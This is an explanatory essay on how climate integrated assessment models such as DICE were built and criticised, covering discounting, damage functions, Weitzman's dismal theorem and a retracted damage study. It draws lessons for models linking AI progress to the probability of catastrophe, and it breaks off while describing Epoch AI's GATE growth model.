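# Models linking AI progress to the probability of catastrophe, and the lessons of climate economics

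## How climate models get from emissions to economic damage

An integrated assessment model is a set of equations that links several fields. In climate economics, the equations run from economic activity to greenhouse gas emissions, then to warming, economic damage, and advice on how much to spend on cutting emissions. Several groups have tried to build similar models for artificial intelligence (AI). They try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from computing power and capability, meaning what AI systems can do. The worst catastrophes are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. Some groups also recommend how fast to develop AI or how much to spend on making it safe.

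Some researchers estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by splitting the path to it into premises and multiplying the probabilities. Others poll experts, and others add a chance of extinction to the equations that economists use for growth. Climate economics is a good benchmark for all these methods because it began more than four decades earlier and its practitioners have argued in public about which of their equations to trust.

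William Nordhaus pioneered these models in 1979 (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024, *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*). His model DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) dates from around 1990 and is still the most widely used. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest published version, DICE-2023. The working-paper draft of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives many of the parameter values alongside the equations, so readers can follow the calculation from emissions to economic damage by hand.

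### From output to temperature

DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes a single good, and it moves forward in steps of five years. Output Q depends on capital K, labour L and the level of technology A:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Climate enters through the two brackets at the front. Ω is the fraction of output that warming destroys, and Λ is the fraction spent on cutting emissions. Both reduce what people have left to consume or invest, so damage in one period also slightly reduces capital in the next. The modellers supply the paths of population and technology as inputs. That is a reasonable shortcut for climate, but a model of AI progress has to explain technological progress.

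In 2020, each thousand dollars of output produced about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a ratio that at first falls by about 1.5 percent a year. Land use and other greenhouse gases add to the total. Policy sets the control rate μ, the share of emissions avoided, at a cost of Λ = θ × μ^2.6 as a share of output. With θ at 0.109 in 2020, eliminating all emissions that year would have cost about 11 percent of world output. Halving them would have cost 0.109 × 0.5^2.6, or 1.8 percent, because the first cuts cost much less than the last. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost of full elimination to fall to 2.7 percent of output by 2100.

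The next step converts emissions into an atmospheric concentration. Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere at several different rates, which DICE-2023 represents with four reservoirs. The new version also accounts for saturation, meaning that land and ocean absorb a smaller share as emissions accumulate. In the multi-model comparison that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

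Concentration then determines radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide the formula is 3.93 × log₂(M/M₀), where M is the carbon in the atmosphere and M₀ the amount before industrialisation, so every doubling adds the same 3.93 watts per square metre. *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* (Hausfather, 2018) put the concentration at around 408 parts per million, against 280 before industrialisation, which gives a forcing of about 2.1 watts per square metre.

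Temperature responds to rising carbon dioxide with a delay. DICE splits the response into a quick part, with a time constant of about four years, and a slow part representing the deep ocean, with a time constant of 236 years. If atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level, the quick part would contribute about 1.7°C of warming within about a dozen years, and the remaining 1.3°C would take centuries.

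### Climate sensitivity

The sum of those two parts, 3.0°C, is the model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling carbon dioxide. It is the best-known example of a sensitivity parameter, which measures how much an outcome changes per unit of input. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the planet by a bit more than 1°C, according to Hausfather. Feedbacks cause the rest of the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds are the hardest feedback to estimate because some changes in cloud cover cool the surface and others warm it.

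Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate of climate sensitivity in 1896. The modern history starts with the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the report of a study group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. It put the most probable value near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The evidence was thin. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on ruling out low sensitivity traces the range largely to the first two global climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. The group also saw that the ocean would delay warming, and the report's foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

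The range hardly changed for decades. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put it at 2 to 4.5°C. Its next assessment, in 2013, lowered the bottom of the range back to 1.5°C, leaving the top at 4.5°C, partly because studies of measured warming had produced low values. It gave no best estimate. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), part of the sixth assessment, narrowed the range. It gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range (at least a 66 percent chance) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least 90 percent) of 2 to 5°C.

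So after 42 years the central value was still where Charney's group had put it. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that the 1979 range was far too narrow for what scientists knew at the time, so the constant range concealed real progress. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, credit the eventual narrowing to combining several kinds of evidence: better understanding of feedbacks, warming since 1850, ancient climates such as the last ice age, and statistical links between models and observations. They no longer counted climate model output as a separate line of evidence. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, have since argued for a higher value based on cloud observations.

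### The damage function

Up to this point the chain is physics and accounting. The damage function, which gives the share of output lost at each temperature, is the link that Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call the thorniest issue in the field. Theirs is a quadratic:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is the warming since 1765, in degrees Celsius. At 2°C the loss is 0.003467 × 2², or 1.4 percent of world output. The loss rises to 3.1 percent at 3°C and 12.5 percent at 6°C. Doubling the warming quadruples the loss, and each further degree adds a larger loss than the one before.

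The coefficient is the sum of three estimated losses at 3°C. A synthesis of published damage studies contributes 1.6 percentage points, and a study of tipping points, which are abrupt shifts in parts of the climate system, contributes 1 point. The modellers added the remaining 0.5 points, about a sixth of the total, as an openly subjective allowance for what the studies leave out. The studies in the synthesis generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

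In this equation, the loss depends only on temperature. The speed of warming and the time spent at a high temperature have no direct effect, and there is no threshold beyond which losses suddenly increase. Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to the equation because they fitted it to estimates for warming of 1 to 4°C, and the evidence beyond that is very limited. The figure for 6°C is therefore an extrapolation. It implies a world one-eighth poorer than it would otherwise have been, a loss that an economy growing at 2 percent a year would make up in under seven years. Much of the dispute over damage functions is about whether that estimate is believable for a planet 6°C warmer.

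### Welfare and the social cost of carbon

The last link turns consumption into a single score for each possible future. DICE converts consumption per person in each period into utility (a measure of well-being that rises more slowly as people get richer), multiplies it by population and a discount factor, and adds up the periods. A solver then searches for the path of saving and emission cuts with the highest total.

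Under current policies, Barrage and Nordhaus project 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and an annual loss of 4.4 percent of output. On their model's optimal path, warming reaches 2.6°C and the annual loss is 2.3 percent. That path requires a worldwide carbon price of $115 a tonne by 2050, compared with an average of about $6 now. The gain is around $120 trillion in present value, slightly less than one year of world output. These results assume that every country joins and applies the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

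The same model also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the future consumption lost because of one additional tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle, one runs the model with and without an extra tonne in a given year and adds up the discounted differences in consumption. Formally, the social cost of carbon is the effect of a tonne of emissions on total welfare divided by the effect of a dollar of consumption on total welfare, which gives an answer in dollars. For 2020 it is $66 under current policies and $50 on the best path. It is lower on the best path because the world is cooler, and with a quadratic damage curve, extra warming does less harm at lower temperatures. Governments use such figures when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations.

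### Discounting, risk aversion and random draws

Discounting means counting a future gain or loss for less than the same gain or loss today. At a rate r, a loss of D dollars in t years has a present value of D/(1 + r)^t. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now counts for $370 at 1 percent a year, $138 at 2 percent and less than $8 at 5 percent. Economists give two reasons for discounting. One is pure time preference ρ, a lower weight on later generations simply because they come later. The other is growth, because an extra dollar will mean less to people if they are richer. The textbook rule adds the two, r = ρ + φg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and φ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The 2023 draft had ρ at 1 percent and φ at 1.5, so growth of 2 percent would imply a rate of 4 percent. For the published version Barrage and Nordhaus added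 adjustments for risk and arrived at a near-term rate of 4.5 percent. Few choices affect the social cost of carbon more than the discount rate. With a constant rate of 5 percent the cost in 2020 is $32, and with 1 percent it is $485. Tripling the damage coefficient gives only $124.

Risk aversion, usually written γ and sometimes θ, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and therefore how much they would give up to avoid a gamble. In the standard formula, utility is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and the value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ). With γ = 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much from an extra dollar; with γ = 2, a quarter as much. Someone with γ = 0 values a coin toss between an income of $50,000 and one of $150,000 at its average, $100,000. With γ = 1, the toss is worth the same as a certain $86,600, and with γ = 2, a certain $75,000.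 Economists disagree about what the parameter represents in DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus, who write it as φ, say it describes the trade-off between generations and not risk aversion, while Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, presenting the same model, call it risk aversion. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so one number sets attitudes to both inequality over time and risk.

Monte Carlo simulation handles uncertain inputs. The modeller picks a range for each one, draws a value from every range at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a distribution of answers, whose mean can differ from the answer the model gives for average inputs. Suppose that doubled carbon dioxide is equally likely to cause 2, 3 or 4°C of warming. The damage function gives a loss of 3.1 percent at the average of 3°C, but the average of the three losses is 3.4 percent,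 because warming of 4°C instead of 3°C adds more damage than warming of 2°C instead of 3°C avoids. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022) used probabilistic inputs of this sort and reported a mean social cost of carbon of $185, with 90 percent of the distribution between $44 and $413. Such a range covers only the uncertainty the modeller has put in. Every draw uses the same equations, so more draws will not reveal that an equation has the wrong shape.

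### Hazard rates

DICE does not need the concept that most AI models turn on. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To get from a hazard rate to a probability over a longer period, add up the hazard across the period, call the sum H, and compute

P = 1 − exp(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each short interval. A hazard of 0.5 percent a year for 20 years gives H = 0.10 and P = 1 − exp(−0.10), or about 9.5 percent. This is less than 10 percent because each year's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The difference between H and P is trivial at low values but large at 5 percent a year for 20 years, when H is 1 and the probability is 63 percent.

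The probability of catastrophe, P, depends only on the hazard rate added up over time. A hazard of 1 percent a year for ten years carries the same risk as 0.5 percent a year for twenty, if there is no risk afterward in either case. This makes the hazard rate convenient for studying the speed of AI progress, since a policy can change how high the hazard is, how long it lasts, or both.

### The same chain for AI

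The table below sets the links of an AI model beside their counterparts in DICE. Few AI models contain all of them.

| Link | In DICE | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Economic output and the emissions it brings | Computing power, research effort, money |
| Capability | Carbon concentration and temperature, the quantities that drive damage | An index of what AI systems can do, or scores on tests |
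| Hazard | No counterpart: temperature leads straight to damage | Chance of catastrophe per year or month at a given capability and level of safety work |
| Loss | A percentage of output, rising smoothly with temperature | Usually everything if the catastrophe happens, and nothing if it does not |
| Welfare | Discounted utility of consumption | The same sum, with each year weighted by the chance that humanity is still there |
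| Policy | Carbon price, emission cuts | Speed of development, spending on safety |

The biggest difference is in the row for loss. A climate damage function gives a graded loss, such as 3.1 percent of world output at 3°C. Most AI risk models give the probability of a single all-or-nothing loss. A 3.1 percent chance of extinction lowers expected output by the same amount in the year it would occur, but extinction also removes all output in later years, and the standard utility formula cannot assign a value to it. When γ is 1 or above, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the modeller has to decide separately how bad extinction is.

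Economists can estimate part of the damage curve from many small losses by comparing hot years with mild ones, or hot regions with cool ones. The AI counterpart of climate sensitivity would be the rise in yearly hazard for each doubling of computing power. There are no past extinctions from which to measure it, so modellers have to rely on indirect evidence and judgement.

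## What critics and defenders of climate damage models established

Climate modellers can measure far more than anyone modelling an AI catastrophe, yet they still rely on judgement for large parts of their models. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this makes the models' numbers unreliable. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and warned that they give policymakers a false impression of precision. He objected to economists and governments taking a carbon price from the results, but not to Nordhaus's early work, which helped economists see how emissions, temperature and output affect each other.

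### Inputs that decide the answer

The Stern Review, a 2007 study for the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern, implied a social cost of carbon of more than $200 a ton. In 2008 Nordhaus's model implied about $20 or less. Most of the gap comes from discounting. Stern gave later generations almost the same weight as the present one (ρ near zero, φ = 1), while Nordhaus chose values to match market returns (ρ = 1.5 percent, φ = 2). If consumption grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rate r = ρ + φg is about 2 percent for Stern and 5.5 percent for Nordhaus. Damage a century from now then counts for about 29 times as much under Stern's assumptions as under Nordhaus's.

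Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, concluded that the choice of discount rate nearly determines the social cost of carbon, and that the choice of model hardly matters. Barrage and Nordhaus's own results support him, since the discount rate changed their estimate of that cost far more than the damage coefficient did.

Research alone cannot settle the discount rate, because it depends partly on how much people alive today ought to care about people not yet born. A working group of US government agencies ran three models to produce an official social cost of carbon. It picked a middle rate of 3 percent and arrived at $21 a ton, which it later raised to $33, but it never claimed that 3 percent was correct. Pindyck worries that a modeller who already favours a strict or lenient policy can pick a rate to match and present the result as science.

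### An equation without a theory

Pindyck called the damage functions in most models "completely made up". Modellers usually choose coefficients that give a loss of 1 or 2 percent of output at 2°C and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C, because those figures match common opinion. Nordhaus pointed to a 2007 IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of world output, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of models like his.

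Economists also disagree about whether warming reduces the level of output or its growth rate. In DICE it lowers the level of output in a given year. Pindyck expects it to slow growth, because destroyed ecosystems do not come back and money spent on coping with heat is not available for research and investment. He cites Dell, Jones and Olken, who found in fifty years of weather and output data for 136 countries that higher temperatures reduced growth rates but not levels. The distinction matters because growth losses compound. A 0.25 percent loss in the level of output stays at 0.25 percent, but if annual growth falls from 2 percent to 1.75 percent, output is 17 percent lower after 75 years.

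The shape of the curve matters just as much at high temperatures. DICE-2023 squares the temperature and gives a loss of 3.1 percent at 3°C. If a modeller cubes it instead, as in an example of Pindyck's, and keeps the same loss at 3°C, the two curves differ by only half a percentage point at 2°C (1.4 percent against 0.9), which would be very hard to detect in economic data. At 6°C the squared curve gives a loss of 12.5 percent and the cubed curve 25 percent. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) reports that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman suggested adding a term with a high exponent, so that the world loses 50 percent of its output at 6°C. Evidence from mild warming does little to help modellers choose among these three estimates of the loss at 6°C.

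Pindyck was nearly as pessimistic about estimating climate sensitivity. He used a simple formula in which sensitivity equals S₀/(1 − f), where S₀ is the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2°C, and f is the strength of the feedbacks. Sensitivity is 3°C if f is 0.6, 6°C if f is 0.8 and 12°C if f is 0.9, so even modest uncertainty about f means that sensitivity could be very high. Pindyck thought f might be unknowable, but the IPCC has since narrowed its range for sensitivity. Nobody has made comparable progress on the damage function.

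### Random draws and missing catastrophes

Some modellers answer these doubts with Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck replies that nobody knows the right distributions to draw from. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, adjusted them to have the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming. He adds that random draws cannot correct an equation whose form is wrong. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks*, also point out that modellers commonly draw each input independently, even though some are physically linked, such as climate sensitivity and the rate at which the ocean takes up heat.

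Pindyck's most important criticism is that the models leave out catastrophe. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely warming does too little damage in present value to justify drastic cuts in emissions. The case for them therefore rests on a small chance of something much worse, and a curve fitted to mild warming contains no information about such an outcome.

Newer models do include abrupt disasters. Cai, Judd and Lontzek built a version of DICE called DSICE in which the climate can tip into an irreversible state, for example through the collapse of an ice sheet. As Cai sets it out, the chance of tipping in a given period is

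p = 1 − exp(−h × (T − T₀))

for any temperature T above a safe threshold T₀. This is a hazard rate that rises with temperature, which makes DSICE the closest relative in climate economics of the AI models that attach a hazard to capability. If h were 0.3 percent a year per degree, a world two degrees above the threshold would face a 0.6 percent chance of tipping each year. With five tipping risks that affect one another, the initial social cost of carbon came out nearly eight times higher.

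That result shows that such models can represent catastrophe, which critics had said they could not do. The result depends heavily on the hazard rate and the size of the loss, and modellers still have little data for choosing either.

### The case for keeping the models

The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, and separately John Weyant, defended the models in the same journal symposium as Pindyck. As Pindyck sums up the defence, every model simplifies, and climate and the economy interact in too many ways for anyone to follow unaided. A government that regulates power stations needs some figure for the harm from carbon, and without a model it would have to guess. Experts who offer an opinion also have a model of some kind in their heads, so it is better to write it down. Rising and colleagues, who accept many of the criticisms, add that a shared model gives people from different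 disciplines and with opposing views something to work on together.

The strongest of these arguments is the one for writing the model down. A reader who objects to the subjective allowance in Barrage and Nordhaus's damage coefficient can remove it and recalculate, but can't do the same with an expert's hunch. A written model also keeps the analysis consistent, since the same discount rate has to apply to a policy's costs and benefits.

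Pindyck accepts that models are useful for teaching and for organising thought, but he doubts that people treat them as modestly as this defence requires. He cites the *Limits to Growth* debate of the 1970s, when computer simulations predicted that the world would run out of resources and its economies would shrink. The simulations largely restated their authors' assumptions and left out the way rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes. In his account, the public trusted them because they ran on a computer. Large climate models carry the same danger, since few people who read the headline figure will inspect the equations.

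### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) accepted the standard economic framework but argued that, by its own logic, it breaks down when a catastrophe has no known limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

If consumption today is 1 and consumption in the distant future is C, then Y = ln C is 0 when consumption doesn't change and a large negative number in the case of ruin. With risk aversion γ, an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−γ) = exp(−γY). The average of this value over all possible futures, called the expected marginal utility, is how much people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit later, ignoring pure time preference.

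Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known spread s. The average is then

exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

This is always finite, but it grows extremely fast with s. With γ = 2 and μ = 0, it is 7.4 when s = 1 and about 66 million when s = 3.

In practice, nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which always leaves some probability on very large values. Averaging the bell curve over all possible values of s gives the Student-t distribution. It looks much like the bell curve in the middle, but its tails are fat, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. For large y, the probability density at Y = −y falls roughly like 1/y^m, where m rises with the amount of data.

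Meanwhile the value of an extra unit of consumption rises like exp(γy), and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. If γ = 2 and m = 20, which represents a good deal of data, the product y⁻ᵐ exp(γy) is about 5 × 10⁻¹² at y = 10 and about 7 × 10⁴⁶ at y = 100. With more data, the product becomes large only at higher values of y, but its total over the whole tail is still infinite.

The infinity, however, comes from outcomes such as y = 10, where consumption is one 22,000th of today's level and everyone would already have starved. Weitzman therefore sets a floor D below which people die, and ties it to the value of a statistical life, which regulators infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If someone pays $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, that value is $10 million. Weitzman uses a similar quantity, λ, for civilisation as a whole, measured in multiples of consumption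 per person. For γ = 2, the floor is D = 1/(1 + λ). Formally, the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

The practical consequence is easiest to see in what people should pay to remove a small risk. With γ = 2, utility is 1/D − 1/C, which equals 0 at the floor and λ at today's consumption. A catastrophe with probability p lowers expected utility by pλ, and giving up a share w of consumption for certain lowers utility by 1/(1 − w) − 1. Setting the two equal gives

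w = pλ/(1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's example, p = 0.5 percent and λ = 1,000, so people should give up 83 percent of their consumption. The table gives results from the same formula for other values of λ.

| Assumed value of civilisation (λ) | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 33 percent |
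| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 83 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 percent | 98 percent |

Weitzman takes 100 as a rough figure for one human life and thinks the figure for civilisation must be much higher, but nobody has a way to measure it. The answer therefore ranges from a third of all consumption to nearly all of it, depending on a number the modeller has to assume.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, derived those conditions for a simpler version. It assumes that the probability density of consumption c shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero, so a lower k means a fatter tail. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), where γ measures risk aversion, and its average is infinite only if γ is at least 1 + k. A fat tail therefore produces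 an infinite average only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

The theorem also requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this absurd because it implies that a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of impact. Real societies accept some tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He adds that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, the fat tail of the damage they might cause would not affect what a society should do.

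To see how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus examined ten-year declines in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The estimated tail exponent was 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70 percent. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, the infinity would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

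This evidence is weaker than it looks because each collapse hit one country while others could still trade, lend and send aid. The sample includes no decline that struck every country at once. The tail may also get fatter further out, since the exponent is lower for the worst cases.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) had already conceded to Nordhaus that the infinity is not literal. He argued that capping the losses or trimming the tail gives a finite number, but one that depends heavily on where the cap goes. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own DICE model uses the utility function that Nordhaus rejects in his critique. Nordhaus had argued that societies can learn and correct course if warming turns out worse than expected. Weitzman replied that the correction might come too late, because about 35 percent of any added carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century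 and 20 percent after a thousand years.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the probabilities of extreme warming. Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity, allowed for extra carbon released by thawing soils, and put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 percent and above 20°C at 1 percent. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain", and Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper ends of separate studies exaggerates the tail. The IPCC later put the top of its very likely range at 5°C, which makes Weitzman's figures look high, although that range leaves out some of the slow feedbacks he included.

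Nordhaus won the argument over whether the expected losses from climate change are infinite. But Weitzman was still right to make the more modest claim that, where losses have no agreed upper limit, the policy a model recommends can depend mainly on an assumption about the worst case. Both thought the reasoning could apply beyond climate. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible disasters, though he judged climate change more worrying, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement".

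### Damage estimates from data

Economists have gathered a lot of better data, which should in principle settle some of this. They have measured how heat affects harvests, deaths, crime and worker productivity, and have compared national output in warmer and cooler years. Little of this work had reached the main models by 2022, when Rising and colleagues found that the models' damage functions still drew largely on studies from the 1990s. The newer estimates also disagree with one another. Adding up losses sector by sector misses sectors nobody has studied. Regressions on total output miss harm that does not show up in output, and economists still dispute how to run them.

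The most prominent recent estimate came from a paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. *The economic commitment of climate change* projected that warming would cut average world income by 19 percent by 2049, a loss of $38 trillion a year. It also projected a loss of 62 percent of world output in 2100, which the Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not* described as far higher than earlier research had found.

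*Nature* issued a correction in July 2024 for figures printed in the wrong units. In August 2025, it published two critiques that raised much more serious problems. One showed that the results depended heavily on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for the late 1990s contained errors. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62 percent to 23 percent. The other argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are.

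The authors told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms, and they posted a revised analysis the same month. It put the loss by mid-century at 6 to 31 percent, compared with 11 to 29 percent in the original. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version for review.

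By then the paper had 168 citations, Retraction Watch reported in *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had also based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

The episode supports both sides of the older dispute. Outsiders could find the fault because the estimate came from data they could examine, whereas they could not test a coefficient that a modeller made up in the same way. But the retraction came almost twenty months after publication, and errors in a few years of data from one country had nearly tripled the headline estimate of losses in 2100.

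### Asking experts about catastrophe directly

Pindyck proposes skipping most of the chain. He would ask economists and climate scientists how likely various catastrophic losses are, whatever their physical cause, and how far emissions would have to fall to avoid them. The social cost of carbon is then roughly B/ΔE, where B is the present value of avoiding the catastrophes and ΔE is the total reduction in emissions needed.

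In Pindyck's illustration, experts think that within 50 years there is a 20 percent chance of a 10 percent fall in output, a 10 percent chance of a 30 percent fall and a 5 percent chance of a 50 percent fall. The expected loss is 2 + 3 + 2.5, or 7.5 percent of output. The social cost of carbon can then be calculated by assuming that world output in 50 years would otherwise be $300 trillion and growing at 2 percent a year, that the loss is permanent, and that avoiding it takes an emissions cut of 1,000 billion tons. The result is about $158 a ton at a discount rate of 4 percent, $513 at 3 percent and $65 at 5 percent. The method avoids inventing a damage function, but, as Pindyck acknowledges, the discount rate still has almost as much influence as before.

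He later ran such a survey and published the results in 2019 as *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*. He asked experts how likely different economic outcomes were, including a loss of 20 percent or more of output, and how much emissions would have to be cut to avert an extreme outcome. Their answers implied a social cost of $200 a ton or more. When he removed outliers and kept only the experts who felt confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100, still well above the US government's figure at the time.

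Pindyck had expected experts to agree more easily about extreme outcomes than about the details of a model, but their answers varied widely. His method reveals this disagreement, which a single modeller's equation would hide, but it cannot show whether any of the experts are right.

### Five questions for any such model

The climate dispute suggests five questions to ask of any model that turns AI progress into a probability of catastrophe.

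1. What supports the form of the equation? A modeller may have a theory, data from the relevant range, or only a habit of using squares. An AI model in which risk doubles whenever capability doubles needs a reason for that relationship as well as a number to put into it.

2. Which inputs drive the answer? The way to find out is to change them one at a time. If a value judgement such as the discount rate outweighs everything else, people should argue about that judgement directly.

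3. Does the model cover the extreme case, and who decided how bad it is? Most AI models do include extinction, so they escape Pindyck's complaint about omitted catastrophes. They run into Weitzman's problem instead, because someone has to choose the value of avoiding it.

4. Can anyone check any part of the model against observation? Scientists can test climate sensitivity against ice ages and recent warming, but nobody can test the loss of output at 6°C. In an AI model, the growth of computing power is open to measurement in a way that the chance of extinction is not.

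5. Which conclusions survive when the assumptions change? Pindyck rejected the official $21 as an estimate, yet he saw a case for a carbon tax of about that size as a starting point, since he regarded cuts in emissions as insurance against disaster. The advice to put some price on carbon holds up under most of the assumptions in this dispute, and no particular price does.

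## From computing power to capability: what models of AI progress supply

The research institute Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. Unlike DICE, GATE calculates technological progress inside the model. *GATE* (2025) presents it as an integrated assessment model, and it does join engineering and economics in one loop. Investment buys computing power, which is used to automate tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

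### How GATE works

The first part of GATE turns money into effective compute E, which is physical compute C multiplied by the efficiency S of the software that runs on it:

E = S × C

Doubling S therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Research raises S, but further gains get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, and its textbook form is

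growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

where R is research effort and a, λ and β are constants. If λ and β are equal, software that is already 16 times as efficient needs 16 times the effort to keep improving at the same rate. Hardware research works in a similar way, except that better chip designs help only newly installed chips, while better software helps all of them.

The second part turns effective compute into automated work. A model can do a wider range of tasks when it is trained with more compute or given more compute during use. The compute left over for running trained models determines how many "digital workers" the economy has.

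GATE then combines work on different tasks with a formula in which a constant, ρ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In the standard version, total labour is

L = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is the amount of work done on task i. Suppose AI multiplies the work done on half of all tasks by 100 and leaves the other half unchanged. With ρ = −1, total labour only about doubles, because the unautomated tasks hold everything up. With ρ = 0.5, it rises thirtyfold. Labour, capital and fixed resources such as land together produce output, and an imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and investment to give households the highest lifetime utility, much as the solver in DICE does.

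### GATE's projections and its critics

In the article that accompanied its release, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) projects that investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Even with cautious settings for research, in the model the world accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. During that period, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3 percent a year. Output would then double every 12 years at the low end of that range and about every 18 months at the high end.

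Some of this follows directly from the assumptions. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and innovation, and that software alone can replace human labour, even where the work would really need a robot. The planner also sees the future perfectly unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty. With the default settings, it immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Epoch AI's documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts that are more useful for understanding the general dynamics than for their numbers. It also advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks odd, because the solver sometimes fails.

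In a review published by Epoch AI, an outside economist praised the treatment of hardware and software but objected to the constant ρ. As AI improves, a system that once helped an experienced worker may replace or supervise that worker, so ρ ought to change over time. The example above suggests how much could depend on ρ. The reviewer also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, because assuming a perfect planner gives little guidance on what a government should do with real companies.

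GATE has no catastrophe module. Its add-ons cover investors' uncertainty, the movement of displaced workers into other jobs, and research benefits that spill over to other firms. Limits on energy and the heat from computation can hold back growth, but no variable represents the chance of a catastrophe, so the planner never has a safety reason to slow down. The reviewer also noticed this gap, listed loss of control over weapons and biohazards among the harms that AI developers do not bear, and added that slower development might therefore be better for society. GATE covers the inputs, capability and much of the welfare calculation that a model of AI catastrophe needs, but not the hazard or the loss.

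### Measured trends in compute and capability

GATE uses a comparison with the human brain to estimate how much compute full automation needs. Forecasters can instead extrapolate from tests of AI systems, and two measures have become standard.

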